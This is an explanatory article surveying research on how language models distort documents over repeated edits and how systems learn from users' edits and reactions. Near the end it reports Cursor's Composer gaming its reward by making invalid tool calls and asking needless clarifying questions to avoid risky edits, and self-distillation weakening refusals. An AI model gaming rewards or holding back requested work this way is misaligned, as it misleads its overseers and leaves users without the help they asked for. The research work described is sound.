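A reviewer may find the chance of at least one large drop more useful than the average loss. If each round trip has a chance q of a large drop, the chance of at least one over n round trips is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. GPT-5.4 had a large drop in 55% of its runs of ten round trips, which corresponds to a q of about 8%, or one round trip in 13. A reviewer could therefore find several revisions accurate, stop checking, and miss a later one that causes a large drop.

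### When an edit changes the meaning

DELEGATE-52 mostly tests edits with a definite right answer. Prose can change in subtler ways, even in a single revision. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Depending on the test, they asked the models to revise the essay generally, make only the necessary corrections, correct the grammar without changing the content, complete the essay, or expand it.

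One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the argument no longer made sense. It also added a claim that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

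To look for such changes across all the essays, the researchers used software that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. The students' own revisions changed these numbers slightly and in many different directions, while the models' revisions changed them more and mostly in the same direction. The researchers report a worrying shift even when they asked the models only for minimal or grammatical edits.

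Word counts showed a similar pattern. When told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and used 40 to 87% more adjectives. Students revising their own essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. Fixing grammar does not require removing a third of the pronouns, and writers need most of them to speak from experience.

These measurements do not show how often a model reversed an argument. A more formal style can also shift the numbers, even if the claims stay the same. The expert comments asked for content changes, which conflicts with an instruction to correct only the grammar, so some of the rewriting may have been an attempt to follow the comments. The comments can't explain all of it, because the essays' emotional tone changed even more when the models did not see them.

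Because the edits shift essays in a shared direction, their effects could add up over repeated revisions, whereas random changes would partly cancel out. The study covered only one revision per essay, so it did not test this.

Writers may be satisfied with their work despite such changes. In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. Those who had it write much of their essay found the result less creative and less in their own voice than people without access did, but were about equally satisfied. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among these heavy users. Participants chose how much to use the model, so this difference may have arisen because people with weaker opinions relied on it more. Participants who used it mainly for information or advice wrote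 essays much like those of people without it.

### Security flaws in revised code

Code often contains security checks that have no visible effect until someone attacks the program. A model that revises the code for another purpose can remove these checks without affecting how the program normally runs.

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten programs in which neither software tools nor experts had found security flaws. They asked GPT-4o to make each one faster, add features, improve its security or just make it better. They fed each result back with a similar request, for ten rounds, without any human review. The programs averaged 2.1 flaws after the first round and 6.2 in the last three. In one case, the model removed a check on the limits of a block of memory in the first round to save time. Requests for new features led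 to 158 flaws, and even requests for better security led to 38.

The paper's headline figure is a 37.6% increase in critical flaws after five rounds. The original programs had no known flaws, so the increase is presumably measured from an early revision.

Newer models did better in a similar experiment. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had three models each revise 24 short programs for ten rounds under four kinds of request, giving 96 sequences of revisions per model. A scanner that searches code for known security weaknesses found that the number of serious flaws had risen by the end in 10.5% of sequences with GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The average number of serious flaws barely changed for Claude and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

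However, the scanner could miss real damage. When asked to simplify one program, a model deleted the function that checked user input before it reached the database. The remaining code matched no pattern on the scanner's list, so it reported nothing. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 look for this kind of weakness in GPT-5 Nano's work, and it found that these weaknesses had increased in 12.5% of sequences.

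One remedy is to run the scanner after every round and reject any revision that introduces a new flaw. This eliminated the increases that the scanner could detect, but the hidden weaknesses now increased in 20.8% of sequences. Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encouraged the model to attempt bolder rewrites. But the difference could be chance, since it amounts to about 20 of 96 sequences, against 12 without the scan. The result is better evidence that scanning failed to solve the problem than that it made the problem worse.

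### Preventing unwanted changes

The surest way to protect a passage is to not have the model rewrite it. In a targeted edit, the model specifies which words to replace and what to replace them with, and ordinary software leaves the rest of the file unchanged. A detail such as a date can then change only if the model includes it in the edit. *PatchWrite* (2026) applies this idea to scientific manuscripts. Its software limits each edit to a few lines, checks the result automatically and restores the last good version if a check fails. The tests so far cover short articles and one model.

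Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a related method. Their system identifies the parts of a program that protect it from attack, rejects any revision that removes them and tells the model why. Hidden weaknesses then increased in only 2.1% of GPT-5 Nano's sequences. But the model also completed fewer of the requested changes, 77% compared with 100% when nothing blocked it. The system also has to recognise what needs protection, which is easier when that is a function that checks passwords than when it is the sentence in a letter that matters most to a donor.

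Edits can also be too narrow. If the lunch moves to April and the date appears in both the invitation and the postscript, changing only the invitation leaves the letter with two different dates. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a benchmark for editing office documents, requires a model to make every necessary update and preserve everything else. *WordInferBench* (2026) also checks separately whether an edit to a Word document has left the other content intact. *WordEval* (2026) suggests that a model that is good at single edits may still be unable to coordinate several in one document.

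Another remedy is to show the reviewer the differences between versions. Several programmers in the Hacker News thread recommend this for prose as well as code, based on experience rather than an experiment. The officer would see that 14 March had become 4 March even if she had asked only about the opening, and a programmer would see that a function had disappeared even if the scanner reported nothing. Comparing the new draft with the last version she approved works best, because an error introduced three drafts ago won't appear as a change from the previous draft. The comparison helps much less if the model has reworded every sentence, because she then has to reread the whole letter, which a reviewer short of time may not do.

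Starting a new chat with complete instructions helps when earlier attempts are misleading the model, as the tests of split instructions showed, but it does not repair the document. Every edit in DELEGATE-52 took place in a fresh session, and the damage still accumulated because each session began with the previous one's output. The officer should therefore start the new chat from the last version she has checked. The results on length and irrelevant files suggest that she should paste in only the text that needs work.

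Combining several corrections into one request may also help, because the model then rewrites the document fewer times. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 94.0% on tasks that needed one kind of operation, such as sorting or merging, and 82.6% on tasks that needed five. Five separate round trips at 94% each would reduce the score to about 73%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and nobody tested the two approaches side by side.

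## How does a system learn from a person's edits?

A system can turn a person's edits into notes about what the person seems to want and add those notes to the context of later tasks. It can also train the model's weights on the edited texts. Both methods have reduced editing in experiments. But most of those experiments used a language model in place of the user, and a small study that repeated one of them with real people found no convincing benefit.

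### From an edit to a note

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the PRELUDE framework for learning without changing the model's weights. In each round, the user sets a task, the model writes a draft, and the user edits it without explaining why. The system has to guess the preference behind the edits, and it does well if the user needs to edit less over many rounds.

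The edit cost of a round is

c = Δ(y, y′)

where y is the draft, y′ is the edited version, and Δ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens that turns one into the other. Suppose the charity officer cuts two paragraphs totalling 120 words from her 400-word letter and replaces the wrong figure. Counted in words, the cost is 121. The dull paragraphs account for 120 of that and the false total for only 1, because the measure reflects how much she changed and not how much it mattered.

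CIPHER, the algorithm that Gao and colleagues propose for this setting, works as follows:

1. It converts the new task's text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts, and finds the k past tasks whose lists are closest.
2. It takes the notes stored with those tasks. If there are several, a language model merges them into one short description of the user's preference.
3. The model writes a draft from the task and this description.
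4. The user edits the draft, and the system calculates the edit cost.
5. If the cost is above a set threshold, a language model compares the draft with the edited version and describes the preference that best explains the changes. If the cost is at or below the threshold, the system keeps the description it used in step 3.
6. The system stores the description with the task's list of numbers, ready for the next search.

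Without the threshold in step 5, a language model asked to explain the user's edits would infer that she has no preferences when she accepts a draft unchanged. She may have accepted it because it already followed her preferences.

Gao and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged because fine-tuning a separate model for each of millions of users would be expensive and could invalidate the results of safety tests done before release. Notes are also readable, so a user can see what the system has inferred and correct it.

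### A wrong note about the donor letter

Suppose the officer's writing assistant uses CIPHER, and the winter appeal is her first task. There are no notes yet, so she gets the ordinary 400-word draft and cuts the two paragraphs. CIPHER then prompts a language model to describe her general style and formatting preferences in a short phrase, which might be "concise, direct letters". But she likes the longer version and made the cuts because the letter had to fit on one printed page.

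For the spring appeal, CIPHER retrieves this note and the model writes a short letter. The letter fits on the page, so she changes almost nothing, and the system stores the same note again. The note's explanation is wrong, but it led to a good draft, so nothing in her behaviour could reveal the mistake.

Next she asks for a grant report. CIPHER has only two notes, both from appeal letters, and it uses every note it has until it has k of them. The report comes out short, and she adds 300 words of detail. She has to edit a lot, but the system gains a new note, perhaps "detailed, with full figures", which it stores with the report.

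How CIPHER handles the next grant report depends on k. If it retrieves only the closest note, it will probably find the one about detail. If it retrieves up to five, it will find all three and ask the language model for the most common preference, which is still conciseness. She may then have to correct several reports before detail becomes the most common. Retrieving more notes protects against a single bad inference but slows the correction of a repeated one.

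CIPHER would probably record no note about her most important correction, the one involving the £48,000 figure, because its prompt covers only style and formatting. The system would therefore learn nothing about accuracy from it.

### Results with simulated users

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user. The simulated user had a hidden preference for each kind of document, such as news articles retold as playful stories for young children or Wikipedia pages turned into brief bullet points. The system was not told which kind of document it had received.

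The best version of CIPHER reduced the total amount of editing by about 31% on summaries and 73% on emails, compared with no learning. Output from a system that was told the true preference each time needed far less editing still. CIPHER closed about 37% of the gap between no learning and that ideal on summaries, and about 78% on emails.

Storing the notes with their context made a difference when the task was summarizing. A system that inferred one preference from the first five rounds and applied it to everything needed an average of about 65,000 tokens of user edits, compared with 48,000 for a system that learned nothing. A wrong preference can evidently be worse than none, because the model follows it and the user has to undo the result.

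On emails, however, CIPHER was poor at finding similar past tasks. Only about 26% of the notes it retrieved came from the right kind of document, when picking at random among the four kinds would have given 25%. Finding similar tasks therefore can't explain much of the large reduction in editing on emails. Some of the reduction may have come from preferences that suited several kinds of email.

Gao and colleagues found that failures on summaries most often came from the step that infers a preference from an edit. The language model often failed to infer that the user wanted short sentences or a text addressed to "you", even when the edits clearly showed it. The merging step sometimes made this worse by replacing a specific preference with a vaguer one.

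They also had three people edit 20 outputs from CIPHER and from the system that knew the true preference. The edits totaled 211 tokens on average for CIPHER's outputs and 98 for the other system's. But the researchers gave the editors a preference to follow, so this tested whether CIPHER's text matched a stated style, not whether CIPHER could learn a real person's taste.

### Results with real people

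*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with both kinds of participant. GPT-4o summarised Wikipedia articles, and the participant revised each summary for a particular audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. One learning method showed the model the participant's last five edits. Another kept a running list of inferred preferences. Neither searched for similar past tasks, as CIPHER does, so the study did not test CIPHER itself.

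After a single edit from a simulated user, both methods did better than a system that didn't learn, but they stopped improving after that. With real people, showing past edits brought no significant improvement over the course of ten summaries. Drafts based on the running list needed less change by the end, but only eight people used that method, and all of them seem to have only cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou suspect that the method's longer loading times drove away the more careful participants, and conclude that neither method was worth the extra computation.

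In one inferred preference, the language model correctly recorded that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but it did not record the length before or after, and later summaries were no shorter. It also recorded little about which parts the user had removed or why. A model could easily write the same kind of note about the officer's two deleted paragraphs.

Simulated users were easier to learn from because they rewrote more, and more consistently. Their revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people, who often just deleted text. The human evidence is thin. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which left 30. They had also told participants not to take too long. Still, hurried deletion is a realistic way to edit, so a simulation that leaves it out will probably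 make learning look easier than it is.

The study also casts some doubt on edit cost as a measure. People rated each draft before editing it, and the correlation between their ratings and the edit cost was only −0.32, where −1 would mean that edit cost perfectly tracked dissatisfaction. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), a follow-up to PRELUDE, points out that edit cost is a good measure of learning only if it closely tracks the accuracy of the inferred preferences.

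### Memory built from feedback

CIPHER's store of notes is a simple memory, and newer systems do more with theirs. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes some that update facts about the user from one conversation to the next, let old memories fade, or record feedback together with the situation it applies to.

More elaborate memory systems have not clearly used feedback better than simpler ones. In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025) combined 11 datasets, including legal, academic and creative writing tasks, and had a language model play users who commented on a system's answers. They then tested the system on new tasks. Three well-known memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, did not consistently beat plain retrieval, which stores old conversations whole or message by message and looks up the most relevant ones. On tasks with short requests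 and long answers, the model without memory did best.

Ai and colleagues think this is because these systems treat everything as a fact to look up. Storing a fact such as "The user works for a charity" is enough, but a judgment about how the system did a task, such as "The last letter was too long", helps only if the system works out what to do differently. The memory systems did beat simple keyword retrieval on a dataset of questions about long past conversations, the kind of task they were built for. The main experiments used a small model with 8 billion weights, and a stronger one might make better use of the same memories.

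A memory can also be accurate but too broad. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kate, who tells an assistant that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy and asks for a drink, and the assistant brings Coke. She tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and it stores the exception. The system asks a question when it finds no relevant note, but here it found one, so it did not ask. Only a later correction could reveal the error. The same is true if her taste changes, and retrieval can then return out-of-date records. In a case from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), retrieval returned a user's old orders for pork after the user had stopped eating pork.

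Even a correct note in the context does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected real cases in which users had corrected coding agents, and made 19 new tasks to which the same preferences applied. They then checked whether six models followed 29 of these preferences, such as requirements to clean up files. The average shares were:

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
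|---|---|
| No record of earlier corrections | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules, in ordinary language | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, in ordinary language | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions and checks | 70.1% |

The improvement came from stating when each rule applied and checking the agent's work against it. Choosing the relevant rules made no difference by itself. Some agents had repeated a rule in their plan and then broken it, or had put finishing the task ahead of it.

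TellOnce, which Zhou and colleagues built on this result, decides whether a correction should last beyond the current task and where it applies. It turns the correction into a rule with conditions and exceptions and, where possible, adds a check for that rule. If the agent's work fails the check, the system sends it back for revision. For the officer, the rule might be that printed donor letters must fit on one page. Software could check this by counting pages, and the rule would not apply to her grant reports.

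On one set of tasks, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol violated 39% of the applicable preferences with TellOnce and 82% with the best competing memory system. On travel planning, the rates were closer, at 13% and 16%. The corrections in these tests came from simulated users who stated what they wanted, which a system learning from edits would have to infer.

### Three signals from one edit

Notes take up space in the context and work only if the model follows them. Training on edits avoids both problems by changing the model itself. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a single edit supplies three signals that researchers usually study separately. The officer's shortened letter is a text to imitate, the draft and the letter form a preference pair, and the amount she changed is a quantity to reduce.

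Each signal has its own training objective. In the formulas below, π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to text y for request x, and π_ref is the corresponding probability under the model that wrote the original drafts.

**Imitation** maximises the average of

log π(y′ | x)

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the edited texts and ignores the drafts. It works best when those texts are close to what people ideally want. If a person fixes only the opening and leaves a clumsy ending, the model learns to write the clumsy ending too.

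**Preference learning** maximises the average of

log σ(β log[π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)])

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula and β is a number that sets how strongly the model should stay close to the original. This is direct preference optimization. Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5. Suppose that β is 1 and that training makes the edited letter twice as likely and the draft half as likely. The difference is then log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39, and σ gives 0.8.

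This objective suits partial edits because it requires only that the edited letter be better than the draft, not that it be good. But the training data must cover enough different texts to distinguish good models from bad ones. Because the objective depends only on the gap between the two ratios, training can also succeed by this measure while making the edited letter less likely, as long as the draft's likelihood falls even more.

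**Cost reduction** minimises the average of

f(x, y) + β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

over texts y that the model writes during training. Here f is a separate model that has learned to predict how much a user would edit a text. The other term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one used for InstructGPT. In theory, this approach is best when the edited texts are far from ideal and the data are poor for preference learning, provided that edit cost is easy to predict and the original model already gives good texts a reasonable chance.

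Training can exploit errors in f, as it can with any learned score. To guard against this, the theoretical version uses the highest cost that any plausible predictor gives. That maximum is impractical to compute, and Misra and colleagues did not test this objective.

### How quickly edits could lead to the ideal

Misra and colleagues also prove a lemma about how much closer editing brings a model's drafts to the ideal. It measures distance by total variation, which compares the probabilities that two sources give to every possible text. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the sources never produce the same text. The lemma is

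distance after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before editing

where γ is the lowest probability, whatever the draft, that the user will turn it into the ideal version. This is called a contraction because each round of editing shrinks the largest possible distance by at least the same proportion.

The proof depends on two assumptions. One is that the user has a stable standard. If the ideal model is three times as likely to produce version B as version A, she must be three times as likely to change A into B as B into A. Editing would then leave the overall distribution of the ideal model's outputs unchanged, because changes in one direction would balance those in the other.

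The other assumption is that she produces the ideal version with probability at least γ, even from a terrible draft. So a share γ of the edited texts will be the same whether the drafts come from the current model or from the ideal one, and the two sets of edited texts can differ only in the remaining 1 − γ.

Suppose the distance starts at 0.9 and, after each round, a new model learns to reproduce the edited drafts exactly. With γ = 0.2, the distance is at most 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 after one round and 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.10, after ten. With γ = 0.02, it could still be about 0.74 after ten rounds, and the lemma guarantees a distance of at most 0.10 only after 109 rounds.

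The lemma also explains the main weakness of imitation. With γ = 0.2, a model trained once on the edited drafts could remain 0.72 from the ideal however many edits it saw, because more data would help it reproduce those drafts but wouldn't make them any better. In theory, preference learning has no such limit, because the user's edits only need to move a draft in the right direction.

These guarantees are weaker than they look. γ = 0.2 literally means that the officer has a one in five chance of turning any letter she receives into the single best letter, word for word. For anything longer than a sentence or two, the real chance is probably tiny, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless. Actual progress could be faster than the guarantee implies, since the lemma gives only an upper limit on the distance.

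A real user's standard may also shift, which would violate the other assumption. "Ideal" here means a balance between needing little editing and staying close to the original model. If the officer never noticed the £84,000, she would leave a letter containing it unedited, and that letter could count as ideal.

### Users who fix everything and users who fix part

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on edited summaries and emails, using tasks and hidden preferences adapted from PRELUDE. The users were again simulated, this time by Qwen 3 32B. "Strong" users edited each draft to satisfy every preference on their list, while "weak" users chose only some of the preferences each time. Both had the same ideal text, but weak users were less likely to reach it in one edit, so their γ was lower.

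Each model trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails and wrote 200 new texts for a strong user. The table gives the average number of changes the user made, divided by the number of words in the draft. This value can exceed 1 when the edited version is longer than the draft.

| Training method | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
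|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, imitation worked as the theory predicts. It reduced the edit cost from 0.95 to 0.54 when the training edits came from strong users, but barely reduced it when they came from weak users. The weak-user result varied a lot between runs. When a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user at test time, imitating weak users slightly lowered the cost, from 0.86 to 0.77, but imitating strong users still helped far more.

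Preference learning did better than imitation with weak users on both tasks, and its results on emails were the same for both kinds of user. But on summaries with strong users, it left the model worse than no training. Models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repeated text before measuring how much editing was needed. The remaining damage may help explain the 1.08 figure.

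Training on both objectives together gave by far the best summaries. The model learns what to write from the edited text and what to avoid from comparing that text with the draft. But this method barely helped on emails with weak users, where preference learning alone reached 0.34. Misra and colleagues suggest they may have weighted the two objectives incorrectly.

Their other combination trains a model with each method and then learns during use which one suits the user. For each task, it picks the model with the lowest average edit cost so far, after adjusting the averages in favor of models it has rarely tried. It was never the best method in the table, because it uses worse models for some tasks, but it was never more than about 0.09 behind the best. That makes it a reasonable choice for a company that doesn't know whether its users edit thoroughly.

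These methods need a lot of data, which limits who can use them. An officer who edited 20 emails a week would need almost ten years to produce 10,000. Training on edits is therefore more realistic for an organisation or a large group of users than for one person, and the model then learns what their edits have in common. Notes are more practical for learning one person's habits, since CIPHER can start with a single edit.

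Work with human annotators also supports using edits as preference pairs. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that pairs made by revising a single highlighted passage improved the same small Llama model more than ordinary pairs, in which an annotator chooses between two separate answers. One likely reason is that two separate answers differ in many ways, while a targeted revision makes it fairly clear which change made the answer better.

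### How much to ask of the person

Editing takes effort, so a system might ask people for something easier. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, compared four ways to give feedback. They showed 136 people short video clips with descriptions, half of which contained errors. Each person used one method throughout, for up to 100 clips in 30 minutes:

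- answering yes or no to whether the description was right
- selecting the wrong words
- selecting the wrong words and typing corrections
- writing freely, which could mean rewriting the description or adding detail

Yes-or-no answers were fastest, followed by selecting words. Correcting words and writing freely took longest, with no clear difference between them overall. Everyone sped up as the session went on.

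The researchers also scored the feedback by how many parts of each description, such as the person, action or object, participants handled correctly. Free writing scored highest overall, partly because people could earn extra points by adding accurate details. In the last quarter of the session, however, it scored lower than selecting or correcting words. By then, people who wrote freely were working faster than those who corrected words, but less carefully. Scores for selecting and correcting words declined less, perhaps because these methods direct attention to each word.

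Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to fine-tune two models that judge whether a description matches a video. Their accuracy was:

| Feedback used in training | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words corrected | 84% | 68% |
| Free writing | 90% | 75% |

More detailed feedback generally produced better models, but yes-or-no answers achieved much of the gain with a fraction of the effort. Marking which words were wrong took longer than answering yes or no and worked no better. People may disagree about exactly which words are wrong, and a model given only the marked words isn't shown what should replace them.

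The researchers also had a language model turn the simpler feedback into full sentences, to get the benefits of free writing without people having to write it. With corrections, this raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%. With yes-or-no answers, accuracy fell from 65% to 26%, because the language model had to invent what was wrong with the description. CIPHER has a similar problem when it has to explain a deletion.

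The accuracy figures are much less certain than the findings about people. The models trained on 80 clips and were tested on only ten. They were also given the person's feedback with each description, so a model could do well by repeating a reviewer's "no" without analyzing the video. The figures therefore depend partly on how well the models used that feedback, and only partly measure what they had learned from earlier feedback.

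## What happens when a model keeps training on its users' reactions?

A model that keeps training on its users' reactions can improve steadily, as companies report about their own products, but it can also get worse. In one set of simulations, small models collapsed overnight after learning from as few as one to three failures that software had wrongly marked as successes. Whether a model improves depends largely on how well the training signal separates good work from failures. A user's reaction can help separate them only if the user was able to check the work.

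### How the loop works

Misra and colleagues trained their models once, on a fixed set of edits. A company with a product in daily use can train its model repeatedly. It deploys the model, records what users do after each output, turns those reactions into a training signal, updates the weights and deploys the new version. It then uses people's reactions to the new version for the next update.

Each version of the model affects the user reactions that train the next one. If an update makes donor letters shorter, users stop complaining about length and may start complaining about missing details, which the next update can address. Training can also reinforce mistakes. If the system treats a letter with a wrong total as a success because the user said thank you, the next version will write more letters like it, and people may thank it for those too.

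Turning a reaction into a single score loses information. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of two comments, one that an answer is redundant but correct and another that an answer is compact but full of typos. Both might become a score of 0.8, although the answers need different changes.

The reactions also need to be recent. Suppose a company keeps training on last year's complaints that its letters were too long. The model already writes short letters, so more training on those complaints could make them too short, and the old data wouldn't reveal the problem. Data is called on-policy if it comes from the same version of the model being trained.

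Learned scores also go out of date, because a reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from, and training moves the language model's outputs away from those. In the 2026 paper *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, the researchers pause training at regular intervals, have a stronger model grade new answers from the latest version, and retrain the reward model on those grades. Luo and colleagues also collect fresh feedback on the current model's answers in the later stage of their method.

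### Learning from the user's next message

A user's follow-up message often explains what was wrong with a model's reply, and models can usually write a better reply after reading it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to train the model. The method is a form of self-distillation. Distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to each token. In self-distillation, the student and the teacher are the same model, but the teacher has extra information, here the user's follow-up.

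Suppose the chatbot's letter opens with "Hey everyone" and the officer asks for a more formal tone. The method works as follows:

1. The model receives the conversation so far and writes a reply.
2. The user responds with another message.
3. The same model receives the original conversation again, with the user's response added as a hint. It does not write a new reply. The software only calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of the first one.
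4. The software compares these probabilities with the original ones.
5. Training makes a token more likely if the hint raised its probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

The signal for the i-th token of the reply is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

where x is the conversation, o the user's response, yᵢ the token and y₍<ᵢ₎ the tokens before it. If "Hey" had a probability of 0.20 without the hint and 0.02 with it, the signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely. If the request for formality doesn't affect the probability of the appeal's total, the signal for that figure is 0. After training, the model should open such letters more formally without needing the hint.

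Unlike the method of Liu and colleagues, which gave noisy results, self-distillation identifies which parts of the old answer to change and doesn't need a new one. It also tends to ignore messages without feedback. When a user asked for an email and then for the answer to 27 × 4, the training signal was close to zero throughout the email.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations. They first used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback, and then a random sample of the same size. The scores were:

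| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | IFEval (following instructions) | ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

Training on the selected conversations improved every score a little. Training on the random ones gave smaller gains and slightly lowered the maths and coding score. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained more on AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, but it lost about a point on maths and coding. When the researchers trained it to imitate the chatbots' answers in the logs, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9. The improvement therefore came from the users' responses, not from copying the chatbots' answers.

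These tests used logs of users' reactions to answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so they did not run the full loop. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries and trained on the reactions of a simulated user who liked them concise and casual. After 50 interactions, an LLM judge preferred the trained model to the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge, which probably made the task easier than pleasing a real person.

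The method cannot distinguish requests that should apply to everyone from those that shouldn't, so one user's request for vegan pasta could slightly change other people's recipes. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that repeated self-distillation can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, even when the feedback is harmless and approving. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) describes how a student model's quirk can become more common with each update because the teacher shares it and gives it a high probability. In severe cases, the model collapses almost completely.

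### Learning from the code that people keep

Programmers often provide better evidence than chat users, because they usually have to change code that doesn't work before they can move on. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent Cloud that learns from the code programmers leave in place.

The system suggests code at the cursor as a programmer types. It records the text on either side of the cursor and tracks what appears in between. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system treats the code in the gap as the right answer, whoever wrote it. A language model trims this code to what the programmer needed at the time of the suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the suggestion model to produce the remaining code.

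Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that acceptance did not rise only because the suggestions were safer. Acceptance among users outside the company rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The team was also improving how it extracted and filtered the data over this period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from repeated training alone.

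Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code people leave behind may be a quick workaround. The model would then learn to suggest the workaround, and programmers in a hurry might accept it.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which the company published in March 2026, describes the process. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the current version.

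Cursor reports that in a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Composer is Cursor's own product, and the company does not give the number of users, the length of the comparison or the margin of error. The figures suggest a modest improvement, but outsiders can't judge how reliable they are.

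Cursor's Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file. The training system originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so those examples never received a negative reward, and Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including them as negative examples.

A model can learn such a trick without planning it. Penalties make working calls on hard tasks less likely, and the probability those calls lose has to go to other outputs. Broken calls can therefore become more likely even if they never earn a reward.

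Clarifying questions caused a subtler problem. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Suppose a good edit scores +1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good then averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking a question scores better. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but Composer learned to ask them to avoid risky edits. Without a fix, it would have edited code far less often. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

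Echo's developers also had to keep their model from suggesting too little. Their training data included cases where the right suggestion was no code, but too many of these made the model suggest nothing when it should have helped. In a set of 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten with code worked best.

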